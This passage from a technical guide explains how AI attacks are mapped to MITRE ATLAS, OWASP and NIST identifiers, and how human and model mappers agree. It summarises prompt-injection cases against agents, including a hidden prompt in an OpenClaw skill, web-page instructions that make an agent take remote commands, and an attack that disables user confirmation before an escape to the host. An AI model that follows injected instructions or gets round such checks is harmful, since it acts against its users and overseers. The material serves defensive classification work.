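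No row is marked "equal". The best candidate would be the parent technique, AML.T0051, paired with LLM01:2026, since both cover direct and indirect injection and some jailbreaks. But Damianakis and Psounis note that OWASP's examples for LLM01 include using a model's fine-tuning interface to work out which text will succeed. That is preparation for an injection, while AML.T0051 covers the injection itself. An organisation could reasonably treat the two codes as equal in a summary for managers, but not in the data that its software converts.

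### Why crosswalks can't be chained

If one table links catalogue A to catalogue B and another links B to C, joining them usually doesn't give a valid link from A to C, even when both tables are correct.

Suppose 100 attacks fall under code A, and 60 of them also fall under code B. Code B covers 200 attacks in total, 100 of which also fall under code C. How many of the 60 attacks shared by A and B fall under C?

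Anywhere from 0 to 60 of the attacks that A shares with B could also fall under C. B contains 140 attacks that aren't under A, and all 100 of the attacks that B shares with C could be among those, in which case none of the 60 falls under C. The 100 could also include all 60 and 40 others. Both tables would look the same in either case. The remaining 40 attacks under A are outside B, and neither table shows whether they fall under C, so the total number of A's attacks under C could be anything from 0 to 100.

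People sometimes multiply the percentages instead, concluding that 30% of A falls under C because 60% of A falls under B and 50% of B falls under C. This assumes that attacks in both A and B are as likely to fall under C as the rest of B, and that no attack in A but outside B falls under C. Either assumption may be false when the catalogues divide attacks by related properties.

Stated relations at least show which chains hold:

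| A and B | B and C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| A equals B | Any relation | A has the same relation to C as B does |
| A is narrower than B | B is narrower than C | A is narrower than C |
| A is narrower than B | None | None |
| A overlaps B | B is narrower than C | A overlaps C or is narrower than C |
| A is narrower than B | B is broader than C | Nothing |
| A overlaps B | B overlaps C | Nothing |

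Mapping errors usually involve the case in the fifth row, because OWASP's categories are broad and many ATLAS techniques fit inside one. For example, direct injection (AML.T0051.000) and indirect injection (AML.T0051.001) are both narrower than LLM01:2026. Chaining their mappings through LLM01 would link the two techniques, although MITRE separates them by how the injected text reaches the model.

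Joining two tables in the guide by Kiribuchi and colleagues can produce a wrong match. One table links the guide's attack types to NIST codes, and the other links them to ATLAS. The first table links Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts data in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing nearby cells, to NISTAML.031, Model Extraction. The guide's entry for model extraction has the same NIST code, and the second table links that entry to AML.T0024.002, a technique for extracting a model. Software that joined the tables through the shared NIST code would map Rowhammer to AML.T0024.002. But Kiribuchi and colleagues say that ATLAS doesn't include Rowhammer, and they leave its row in the ATLAS table empty.

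They name five attack types that ATLAS lacks, but a chain through the NIST codes would still map three of them to an ATLAS technique. Besides Rowhammer, attribute inference (working out a personal characteristic of someone in the training data) would map to AML.T0024.001, and prompt stealing would map to AML.T0057. The safe way to map A to C is to compare their definitions directly or recode the original attacks. A chained table can still be useful for suggesting pairs to examine, as long as nobody publishes the suggestions as links.

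### How published crosswalks justify their links

Kiribuchi and colleagues list pairs of identifiers in their tables without explaining how the two are related or why they were paired. This suits their purpose of helping newcomers find related material, but it leaves some links hard to interpret. For prompt injection, they list four ATLAS techniques and six NIST codes, which make 24 possible pairs. Some of these are sensible, such as AML.T0056 (Extract LLM System Prompt) with NISTAML.035 (Prompt Extraction), but others aren't, such as AML.T0070 (RAG Poisoning) with the same NIST code.

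The guide gives no ATLAS counterpart for prompt stealing and doesn't explain why, although the same table lists AML.T0056, which covers making a model reveal its instructions, under prompt injection. Perhaps the guide uses "prompt stealing" to mean reconstructing someone's prompt from a model's output, which would be a different attack. The table dates from June 2025 and includes AML.T0058, which is missing from the July 2026 file.

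OWASP's list of agentic threats gives reasons for its mappings, but the relations it describes are vague. For example, it says Resource Overload (T4) extends Unbounded Consumption, which could mean that T4 includes everything in the older category or that T4 is a narrower version for agents. OWASP is more precise about Tool Misuse (T2), which it says Excessive Agency only partly covers. T2 therefore can't be narrower than Excessive Agency, but it could be broader, or the two could merely overlap.

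The crosswalk between OWASP and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is a different kind of table because it relates risks to requirements. A requirement can't be narrower or broader than a risk because it isn't a kind of attack. Readers instead need to know whether meeting the requirement would prevent the failure, limit the damage or only help someone notice it. Meeting every requirement listed beside a risk doesn't by itself show that an organisation has dealt with that risk.

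A fourth approach ties each link to a particular attack. In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) present a tool that draws attack graphs (diagrams of the steps an attacker could take through a system) for applications made of several agents. They tried it on a trip planner and an automatic email responder. The tool needs data on which attacks work on which models. ATLAS doesn't give model versions or attack procedures, so they built a database that does.

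Each record in the database has 12 fields, including the name of an attack procedure, the model version it worked on, an OWASP category, an ATLAS tactic and technique, the tools and permissions involved, the success rate and the source. Record 25, for example, describes Phantom Exfiltration, an attack against Llama3-Instruct-8B. Gandhi and colleagues give it the OWASP category Sensitive Information Disclosure, the ATLAS tactic Exfiltration and the ATLAS technique RAG Poisoning.

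This record supports the claim that at least one attack belongs under both RAG Poisoning and Sensitive Information Disclosure. It doesn't show that RAG poisoning generally discloses information, since an attacker could poison an index just to make a model give wrong answers. With enough records, though, someone could use a database like this to test a crosswalk's claim that one code is narrower than another, by searching for an attack that has the first code but not the second.

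Record 25 also shows a problem with giving each attack a single row. The attacker first planted content in an index, and the exfiltration happened later, when the model acted on that content. The record combines the technique from the first step with the tactic from the second. A reader who took it as a crosswalk entry could wrongly conclude that RAG poisoning is a method of exfiltration. Separate rows for the two steps would avoid this.

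Damianakis and Psounis come closest to stating relations. In their comparison, "or" between two classes means that the placement depends on the particular attack, and a plus sign means that the category combines them. "Partly outside" marks a category that also depends on another property. For AML.T0068, they specify which part of the technique the link covers by adding that the obfuscation codes apply only to encodings. Their notation doesn't show whether a class contains attacks that the original category lacks, so a reader must return to the definitions to tell "narrower" from "overlapping".

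## Checking whether people and models assign the same identifiers

The EchoLeak record and Zenity Labs' mapping of the same attack share only two of the 11 techniques they list between them. Checking the definitions explained most of the differences, but doing that for every attack in a large collection would take too long. A team can instead have two people label the same sample separately and measure how often they agree.

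### Running a labelling test

Both mappers need the same sources, catalogue releases and written rules, and neither should see the identifiers the other assigns. Both also need to label the same items. In *CTI-HAL* (2025), a set of threat reports with ATT&CK labels, one annotator marked 22 passages in a report on a phishing campaign and the other marked 19. Their labels could be compared only where both had marked the same passage. Giving both mappers a finished list of the attacker's actions avoids this problem, but it doesn't test whether they would have written the same list.

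After the comparison, the mappers discuss their disagreements, revise the rules and label a new sample. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of failures in AI services, describes a version of this cycle. Two raters labelled about a fifth of the study's 156 incidents with a draft rulebook, resolved their disagreements and refined the rules. Five engineers then divided up the incidents, and a second labelling of 31 of them matched the first about 90% of the time.

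Some disagreements come from a gap in the rules. For example, the rules may not settle whether reading out a private calendar counts as ASI02, Tool Misuse. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 agent-related events, sets a minimum standard of evidence for each agentic code. For ASI02, the agent must use a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within its granted privileges. Destruction isn't required, so the calendar case could qualify. Other disagreements come from gaps in the source. If an advisory doesn't state whether the agent called a tool, a better rule won't help, and both mappers should record that the evidence is missing.

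The agreement figure to publish is the one measured before the annotators discuss their labels. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns web attacks, pairs of experts first agreed at only 0.22 to 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect, then at 0.93 to 0.97 after calibration. The second range shows that the experts had converged, but not that a newcomer with the same rules would agree with them. On a separate validation set, a fourth expert's agreement was 0.59 on a similar scale.

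### Agreement beyond chance

Two mappers will sometimes choose the same code by luck, especially if they both use one code often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two mappers each assign one of four codes to each of 100 attacks, and both use the codes 40, 30, 20 and 10 times. The probability that both choose the first code by chance is 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. The other three codes add 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.30. If the mappers agree on 75 attacks, kappa is (0.75 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.64, which means they achieved 64% of the agreement possible beyond chance. Researchers usually call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", but that label seems generous here because the mappers gave different codes to a quarter of the attacks.

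Kappa can also be much lower than raw agreement. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of AI agents that diagnose software failures, two reviewers accepted or rejected labels that someone had already filled in. They agreed on 97.4% of decisions about one kind of label, but kappa was only 0.59. The reviewers accepted 96.8% and 96.6% of the labels, so they would have agreed about 93.6% of the time by chance, and kappa is the share of the remaining 6.4 percentage points that they achieved. The same thing happens when mappers answer yes or no for a rare code, because both answer no nearly every time.

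Small samples make any of these figures uncertain. The second labelling of 31 incidents in the study of AI services gave a kappa of 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.00.

### Sets of codes and partial credit

Most attacks need several codes, and two mappers may agree on some of them. Jaccard similarity divides the number of codes in both sets by the number in at least one. For example, {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} share two of four codes, so the score is 2/4 = 0.50. The two EchoLeak mappings score 2/11, or 0.18.

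People usually agree less on sets than on single decisions. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), security engineers agreed on 94.2% of decisions about whether an alert was genuine, but the sets of new findings they listed had an average Jaccard similarity of 81.3%. Jaccard doesn't correct for chance overlap, which matters little with the hundred or so techniques in ATLAS but more with a list of ten OWASP categories.

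The score also depends on how the test scores a correct technique with the wrong sub-technique. Suppose one mapper assigns AML.T0051.001 (indirect prompt injection) and AML.T0077 (LLM Response Rendering), and the other assigns AML.T0051.002 (triggered prompt injection) and AML.T0077. The last column gives F1, another measure of overlap, which is twice the number of shared codes divided by the total number of codes in the two sets.

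| Rule for sub-techniques | Shared codes | Jaccard | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Half credit for the same parent | 1.5 | 1.5/2.5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Compare parents only | 2 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 4/4 = 1.00 |

The same two mappings can therefore score anywhere from 0.33 to 1.00 depending on the scoring rule, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used. Half credit is a reasonable default for a general report, but a team that uses the sub-technique to choose a defence should require exact matches.

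### What studies of human mappers have found

No published study appears to have measured independent agreement on ATLAS techniques or ASI codes. Kumar and colleagues come closest for ASI, having coded 451 records. One curator made or settled the initial labels, rules added more codes later, and a second person checked every record. The second person could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly decline to report an agreement score.

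*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) measured agreement directly for the 2025 edition of OWASP's language model list. Two authors independently labelled 100 GitHub security advisories and reached a kappa of 0.76 and 0.95 on a related measure, Gwet's AC1. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and falls less when one answer dominates, so a gap this wide suggests that one answer made up most of the labels. Reporting only the 0.95 would make the task look easier than it was.

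Work on ATT&CK is the best available guide for ATLAS and the agentic list, but it is indirect evidence. ATT&CK's techniques are older than those in ATLAS and have many more published examples. Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, labelled sentences from 83 incident reports. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CTI2TTP*, had experts label whole reports. For *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers judged whether existing labels were correct. *Modeling Semantic Ambiguity for Attack Technique Extraction* (2026) gives a figure for the *AnnoCTR* dataset (2024), in which a second person labelled nine of the documents.

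| Study | Material | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Whole reports, from a set of 150 | Kappa 0.76 |
| *CTI-HAL* | Reports on the hacking group APT29 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.70 |
| Ryan and colleagues | Samples of 195 and 98 sentences | Mean kappa 0.68 |
| *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* | Existing labels on 147 items in 25 reports | Weighted kappa 0.67 |
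| *AnnoCTR* | Sets of techniques in documents | F1 of 54% |

Krippendorff's alpha is another chance-corrected score, and weighted kappa penalises near misses less than complete disagreements. The rows are therefore only roughly comparable, and the last one doesn't correct for chance. That row's score may also understate how closely experts can agree, because the second annotator in AnnoCTR's agreement study had trained on a similar task in a different field.

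The agreement figure from Ryan and colleagues is probably somewhat high. They found low agreement in a first check, relabelled 981 sentences, and then measured again. They also average over 114 techniques, 27 of which occur only once in the dataset of 2,076 sentences, and a sample of a few hundred sentences provides very little evidence about those 27. Even so, agreement on 49 of the techniques was below the study's target of 0.7.

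Trained people agree on ATT&CK codes well above chance but far from perfectly. Agreement on ATLAS could easily be lower because its prompt injection entries overlap so much.

### Precision, recall and F1

To score a model, researchers compare its codes with a reference, usually a set of labels from experts. Precision is the share of the model's codes that are in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference codes that the model found. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

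F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the six ATLAS techniques in the EchoLeak record are the reference and a model returns eight codes, four of them correct, precision is 4/8 = 0.50, recall is 4/6 = 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. A model that returned every technique in ATLAS would have perfect recall but very low precision.

There are two common ways to average scores over many attacks. A micro-average pools all the codes, so frequent techniques dominate. A macro-average gives each technique, or each document, the same weight. A tool that handles common techniques such as phishing well and rare ones badly will score higher on the micro-average.

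### TRIAGE

*A Systematic Approach to Predict the Impact of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Using LLMs* (Høst, Lison and Moonen, 2025) presents TRIAGE, a tool that suggests ATT&CK techniques for a CVE record. It looks for techniques that describe how an attacker exploits the flaw, what the attacker gains at first, and what the attacker can do afterwards.

TRIAGE combines two methods. The first turns MITRE's guide to mapping CVEs into questions for a language model, such as whether the user ran a malicious file, and looks up the answers in the guide's tables. The second gives the model up to 235 CVEs that people have already mapped, along with descriptions of the techniques, and asks for a ranked list of ten techniques. New suggestions from the first method then replace the lowest-ranked ones from the second.

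Høst and colleagues used 296 CVEs with 806 mappings from MITRE and kept a fifth of the CVEs for testing. These are the test results with GPT-4o-mini, the better of two models:

| Role of the technique | F1, examples alone | Correct techniques in TRIAGE's top ten | Ranking score (MAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the flaw | 0.44 | 82% | 0.65 |
| First gain | 0.40 | 77% | 0.50 |
| Later gain | 0.08 | 80% | 0.18 |

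MAP, or mean average precision, is higher when a tool ranks correct techniques near the top. This matters in the last row, where TRIAGE usually included the right technique for a later gain but ranked it low. The percentages in the third column also make the tool look better than it is. Most of the CVEs have exactly one exploitation technique, so even a list that contains it has nine other entries. Such a list is useful to an analyst who will choose from it, but it would be a poor mapping if software saved all ten.

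The rules helped only with exploitation techniques, where they raised the share found in the top ten from 76% to 82%. Examples mattered more than the rules. In a separate test on 100 CVEs, the ranking score for exploitation techniques fell from 0.59 with 235 examples to 0.27 with none. The same tool would be harder to build for ATLAS, which has far fewer mapped cases to learn from.

### Extracting techniques from threat reports

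The *Threat Report ATT&CK Mapper (TRAM)*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, was an early attempt to find techniques in written reports. It began as an annotation tool with conventional machine learning and later used fine-tuned language models. TRAM covers only 50 techniques and is now useful mostly as a test set for newer tools. Cheng and colleagues found many missing and unsupported labels in the test set and made a corrected version.

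Büchel, Paladini and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Automated TTP Extraction from CTI Reports*, reviewed 40 such projects, rebuilt their 16 basic methods and tested them on the same data. When the set of possible techniques was known in advance, trained classifiers and language models did best. When any ATT&CK technique could appear, an older approach based on rules and word searches beat both. Büchel and colleagues conclude that current tools aren't reliable enough for fully automatic use. Ryan and colleagues report the study's best F1 scores as 0.71 on TRAM data and 0.63 on AnnoCTR. The study's generative model was a small one from 2024, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so its ranking of the approaches may no longer hold.

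Ryan and colleagues tested seven open models of different sizes on single sentences, with 211 techniques to choose from. Without added definitions, the best micro-averaged F1 was 0.22. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters reached 0.32 when software fetched relevant ATT&CK definitions and added them to the prompt. Rewording the prompt made little difference for most models.

Cheng and colleagues built a tool, also named CTI2TTP, that follows much the same steps as a careful human mapper. A language model lists the attacker's actions, and software finds the passage that supports each one. The model then proposes several techniques for each action and checks every proposal against the passage and MITRE's definition. The table compares this method with a single prompt for step-by-step reasoning.

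| Model | F1, single prompt | F1, CTI2TTP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 87.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 62.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 57.9% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 58.0% |

The highest score calls for caution because the method may simply suit GPT-4o. Cheng and colleagues used that model for their main experiments and kept the same settings for the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the test (2026), beat GPT-4o with the single prompt but came far behind it with the full method. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted too many proposals, and a stricter threshold raised its score to 70.9%. The check against definitions was the most valuable step. Without it, GPT-4o's precision fell from 82% to 56%.

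These scores are much higher than those from Ryan and colleagues, partly because a model labelling a whole report has to identify a technique only once, while a model labelling sentences has to identify it every time it appears. Scores also depend heavily on the reference data. With the same single prompt, GPT-4o scored 58% on the new reports from Cheng and colleagues and 13% on their corrected TRAM data. None of the models in these studies is among the strongest available in October 2026, so a current model might score higher.

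### Where the errors come from

Rare codes are difficult for people and models because there are few examples to learn from. With the single prompt, GPT-4o averaged an F1 of 31% on techniques that appeared in fewer than five reports and 63% on those that appeared in more than 20. CTI2TTP narrowed the gap, with scores of 73% and 92%. New ATLAS entries are rare by definition, so a good average score on ATT&CK is weak evidence that people or models will assign them correctly.

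Büchel and colleagues found that performance generally dropped as the number of possible techniques grew. This may be one reason Claude Opus 5.5 did so well in the PIAtlas labelling check, where it had only 34 techniques to choose from.

A model may also invent a code or use an outdated one. Ryan and colleagues put the full list of valid techniques in every prompt to prevent invented codes, and software can reject any code that isn't in the pinned release. An outdated definition is harder to notice. If a model's training data ends before autumn 2025, it may include AML.T0053 only as "LLM Plugin Compromise" and won't include AML.T0093. Supplying the current definitions prevents most of these errors.

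Such filters won't catch a valid code that doesn't fit the text. Llama 3.1 70B assigned Hijack Execution Flow to a sentence that described no technique, apparently because it contained the words "evade" and "execution". Gemma 3 assigned Data Staged, which is about preparing data for theft, to a report that an attacker had "staged" ransomware on several machines. Human mappers make the same errors when they go by titles.

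The reference labels are sometimes wrong, or at least open to dispute. Høst and colleagues examined eight CVEs closely. For one of them, CVE-2021-21975, MITRE's labels list no gains for the attacker, although its own mapping guide points to several. TRIAGE's plausible suggestions for these gains therefore counted as errors. For another CVE, the reference lists 12 later gains, but Høst and colleagues could trace few of them to the guide.

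Reference labels made by chaining catalogues are worse. Høst and colleagues cite a case in which a database of chained links gave 84 techniques where a stricter method gave two. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) compares chained labels with expert labels and uses only the expert labels for training.

Disagreement between annotators also limits what a model's score can mean. If two people reach an F1 of only 54% against each other, a model that scores 54% against one of them may be as good as the other person. A higher score could mean that the model is more accurate or that it has learned one annotator's habits. One annotator's labels aren't enough to tell which, so evaluators should publish the human agreement on the same data next to the model's result.

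### What human review corrects

Human review can remove many false labels. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a search of GitHub for hidden text aimed at AI systems. An automated stage labelled 1,019 items as attacks, and reviewers upheld 32 of them, a precision of 3%. Many of the rejected items were harmless, and 101 were instructions that a project had written for its own tools. The reviewers also read items that the automated stage had put in another category and found 11 attacks there. Checking only the items labelled as attacks would have missed these 11, a quarter of the 43 confirmed.

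In most reviews of machine mappings, an analyst sees a proposed code and accepts it if it seems plausible. This catches obviously wrong codes but does little to catch missing ones, and a reviewer who has just read AML.T0051.001 is less likely to think of AML.T0051.002. The reviewers in *Beyond Fault Localization* accepted about 97% of the labels they were shown. The labels may well have been good, but acceptance doesn't show that the reviewers would have chosen the same ones without seeing them first.

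A team can check whether reviewers and a model agree by having the reviewers code a random sample of attacks without seeing the model's codes, then comparing the two sets. If the reviewers accept 97% of the model's codes when they see them but choose only 70% of them on their own, some of that acceptance is probably deference to the model. Cheng and colleagues similarly hid their tool's predictions from the annotators when they corrected the TRAM labels.

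## What to do when no existing identifier fits

Two careful mappers can also disagree because the catalogue has no good entry for what they see. One forces the attack into the nearest code, and the other leaves the field blank. An agreed order of checks avoids both problems:

1. Search for the behaviour under other names, and read the parent techniques.
2. Ask whether the behaviour itself is new, or only the route it took or the system it hit.
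3. If only the route or target is new, use the existing code, or its parent, and add a local note.
4. If no definition fits, create a local code that nobody could mistake for an official one.
5. If other organisations are likely to meet the same behaviour, propose a new entry.

Many cases need only the first three steps. *Contribute*, MITRE's guidance for ATT&CK contributors, warns that many contributions strengthen existing entries rather than leading to new ones.

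### Checking whether the behaviour is new

The search should cover descriptions, former names and other catalogues as well as current technique names. A February report from MITRE (2026) lists "Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application" under Initial Access, while the July data file has "Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application" (AML.T0093), which is almost certainly the same technique. A mapper who searched the July file for the February name could wrongly conclude that the entry was missing. Other catalogues are worth searching because a behaviour missing from ATLAS may be an ordinary intrusion method that ATT&CK already lists.

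For the second check, it helps to describe the attacker's action in one sentence and then remove the route and the target. For example, users of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, extend it with packages called skills, which they download from a public registry. In January 2026, researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill and shared it there. With the route and target removed, the description is that the attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read and follow, which is indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001). MITRE's report also places third-party skills under its existing entry for compromising AI software in the supply chain. Existing identifiers therefore covered both actions, and only the skill format was new.

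A new route can still warrant its own entry if it needs a different defence. ATLAS already separates direct from indirect injection this way. According to Vectra AI, MITRE's February release added the technique "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool", which seems close to what the researchers did. A team that had used the older codes with the note "arrived in an agent skill" could find those records and consider the new code for them. Without the note, the team would have to reread all its supply chain cases.

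### Local notes and local codes

The note belongs in its own field. A label such as "AML.T0051.001-skill" would fail in any software that looks for exact identifiers.

A local code makes sense when a behaviour doesn't fit even the parent's definition, or when a team needs to count it separately. For example, ATLAS has no good code for EchoLeak's relay through Teams. A sentence in the evidence was enough to record the relay in one attack, but a team that saw it in ten attacks would probably want a code for it.

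OpenClaw's *Contributing to the threat model* asks people to describe a threat in their own words, so they don't need to know ATLAS. The maintainers then check that the threat is feasible and assign it a local code, such as T-EXEC-003, along with an ATLAS mapping and a risk level. The local code identifies a particular threat to OpenClaw, and the ATLAS mapping relates it to attacks on other systems.

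The letters in the middle of T-EXEC-003 distinguish it from ATT&CK's T1566 and OWASP's T3. Another project could choose the same format, though, so a code shared outside the organisation should include the organisation's name, as in ACME-LOCAL-003. Invented codes such as AML.T9001 should be avoided because they look official and would pass a check that tests only the format.

MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021) describes scripts for customising and expanding the framework, so a team can add local entries to its own copy, which is convenient for internal tools. The team needs to mark these entries clearly in anything it exports, since readers will otherwise assume that MITRE wrote them.

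The record for a local code should include:

- a definition and the evidence behind it
- the catalogue release the team searched
- the closest official entries, and whether the local code is narrower than each or overlaps it

### Submitting a proposal to MITRE

Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has new workflows for proposing techniques, mitigations, case studies and broader updates to ATLAS. A contributor can upload a case study as a file, and the website checks that it has the required fields and formats. Passing this check doesn't mean that MITRE has accepted the evidence.

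An organisation that has suffered an attack can also report it through MITRE's AI incident sharing site, which treats submissions as protected information. Companies can join MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense to work on ATLAS directly. According to its *Individual Contributors* page, the Center offers no membership for individuals but encourages them to take part in projects and send feedback.

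For a new ATT&CK technique, MITRE asks for four things:

- a brief description of the behaviour
- references or other evidence that real adversaries used it
- the existing techniques closest to it
- a short explanation of how it differs from them

MITRE excludes techniques from ATT&CK if they are hypothetical or have been used only in a laboratory or a red team exercise. ATLAS accepts weaker evidence, as its Feasible and Demonstrated labels show. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) likewise describes new ATLAS case studies as based on real attacks or realistic red team exercises. A sensible ATLAS proposal would therefore follow the ATT&CK list, except that its evidence could come from an experiment or a test, as long as the proposal says so.

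The explanation of the difference deserves the most care, because a reviewer uses it to check whether the entry is needed. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) is a useful model. For each threat it proposes, it describes what OWASP already covers, the main difference, and why the threat matters when several agents work together. One proposed threat is context confusion, in which an agent works from text by several agents with different roles. For example, an agent that verifies others' work may have to keep their messages apart on a shared board. This threat suits an OWASP list better than ATLAS, because agents can confuse their contexts without any attacker.

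### The techniques that Zenity helped write

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, based its open-source AI Agents Attack Matrix on its own research and other published work. In autumn 2025, Zenity and MITRE adapted parts of this matrix into seven new ATLAS techniques and seven new sub-techniques.

| Technique | Sub-techniques | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | Memory; Thread | Plants content that changes the agent's behaviour in later sessions or for the rest of a conversation |
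| Modify AI Agent Configuration | none | Changes configuration files, which affects every agent that shares them |
| RAG Credential Harvesting | none | Uses a model to find credentials in documents that a retrieval system has indexed |
| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | none | Takes credentials for other services from an agent's configuration |
| Discover AI Agent Configuration | Embedded Knowledge; Tool Definitions; Activation Triggers | Learns what data an agent can reach, what tools it has and what activates it |
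| Data from AI Services | RAG Databases; AI Agent Tools | Uses an organisation's AI service to collect sensitive data |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | none | Sends data out through a tool that can write, such as email |

MITRE's release notes list 15 new entries. The extra one is LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered, which isn't among the 14 that Zenity describes.

Zenity also contributed to five techniques in the first ATLAS update of 2026. It says that the SesameOp backdoor inspired one of them, AI Service API (AML.T0096). SesameOp received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, so its traffic blended in with legitimate use of AI.

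Zenity offers weaker evidence for AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100), which covers luring an AI browser into unintended actions by exploiting how it interprets a page. Zenity illustrates the technique with a hypothetical company whose agent reads a supplier's web page, follows hidden instructions, downloads a file and runs an internal tool. AML.T0051.001 and AML.T0053 already describe those events. An example in which a page's buttons and layout mislead an agent without hidden instructions would better justify a separate identifier.

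Zenity's researchers study how agents fail in real products, and their involvement probably gave MITRE a set of agent techniques sooner than it would have had one alone. But Zenity also has a commercial interest in the result. It tells security leaders that buyers increasingly ask whether vendors map their detections to ATLAS, and calls this alignment a "procurement signal". A company that helps write the entries is well placed to show buyers that its detections match them.

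A contributor's interests can also affect how finely the catalogue divides a subject. Across the two updates, ATLAS gained three techniques for stealing credentials through agents, one each for credentials taken from indexed documents, an agent's configuration and its tools. The division is defensible because each source needs different protection, but it also lets a product that detects all three claim three techniques where a coarser catalogue would list one. A buyer should therefore ask for test results as well as a count of techniques.

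### The OpenClaw investigation

On 9 February 2026, MITRE published an investigation of four OpenClaw cases dated between 25 January and 3 February. Security researchers carried out all four. The last column below matches technique names from MITRE's table to its short case summaries. These matches are a judgement, not MITRE's full mapping of each case.

| Case | What researchers found or showed | Techniques that fit |
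|---|---|---|
| AML.CS0048 | Hundreds of control interfaces were open to the internet, which exposed credentials and let an outsider take over the agent through its chat | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration; LLM Prompt Injection: Direct |
| AML.CS0049 | A skill with a hidden prompt could run code on a user's system | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software; LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| AML.CS0050 | One click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the host machine (CVE-2026-25253) | User Execution: Malicious Link; Modify AI Agent Configuration; Escape to Host |
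| AML.CS0051 | Instructions in a web page could make the agent run a script and then take commands from a remote server | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect; AI Agent Context Poisoning |

In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) describes how the team mapped the behaviour in each incident to ATLAS, drew the order of events and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. The order matters in AML.CS0050, for instance, because the attacker first changes the agent's configuration to turn off user confirmation and then breaks out of its restricted environment. An unordered list of codes would not show that the first action prepares for the second. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Attack Flow v2.2.7* (2022) provides a standard language for describing such sequences.

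MITRE combined the attack paths from the four OpenClaw cases into one graph. The common techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, AI agent tool invocation and changes to an agent's configuration. MITRE recommends using the frequency of each technique to decide which weaknesses to address first. That is reasonable for OpenClaw's users, but four research cases on one product are weak evidence of how often attackers use these techniques elsewhere.

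The new techniques that came out of the investigation are harder to identify. MITRE reports seven that are "unique to OpenClaw", but its table lists 14 technique names without marking the new ones. Five of the 14 had already appeared in the autumn 2025 release notes, and prompt injection is even older. Zenity places two more, AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting and Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation, in the first update of 2026.

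Escape to Host is the clearest candidate, because Vectra AI names it as an addition in the February release. But "unique to OpenClaw" can't mean that the technique works only there, because breaking out of a container is an old problem in ordinary computing, and MITRE says that people had demonstrated or used all of the techniques elsewhere. Comparing the data files from before and after the release would give an exact list of the additions.

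### Whether a low coverage score means a missing entry

Researchers can also look for gaps by listing threats first and then checking the catalogues against them. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) does this for systems in which several agents share tools, memory and messages. The researchers wrote an 86-chapter technical description of such systems, then had a generative AI model look for threats in each part and explain how each threat differed from known risks to a single model. A certified specialist in agent systems reviewed the resulting 1,700 or so candidates, and the researchers organised the threats into 193 items in nine categories.

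Nguyen and colleagues then scored 16 security frameworks from 1 to 3 on each item, with an average of 2 as the expected minimum. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative came first overall. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Framework | Items scored 2 or 3 | Items scored 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 126 of 193 (65.3%) | 28 of 193 (14.5%) |
| MITRE ATLAS | 102 of 193 (52.8%) | 19 of 193 (9.8%) |

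ATLAS covers just over half the items if a score of 2 counts as coverage, but only a tenth if coverage requires a 3. Nguyen and colleagues also state that no framework covers a majority of any category, which could be true if only a 3 counts but can't be true if a 2 does. The overall share is a weighted average of the shares in the nine categories, so a framework with 65.3% overall must reach at least that share in one of them.

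A low score on an item doesn't necessarily mean that ATLAS needs a new entry. Several of the study's items show why:

- An attacker poisons one document in a knowledge base that many agents share. AML.T0070, RAG Poisoning, covers this however many agents read the document, so the existing entry is broader and not missing.
- An attacker steals an account token from one container and uses it to impersonate an agent. This is ordinary credential theft, which belongs in ATT&CK.
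- One agent's unjustified confidence spreads to others that rely on its answers. This can happen without an attacker, so it isn't a technique at all.

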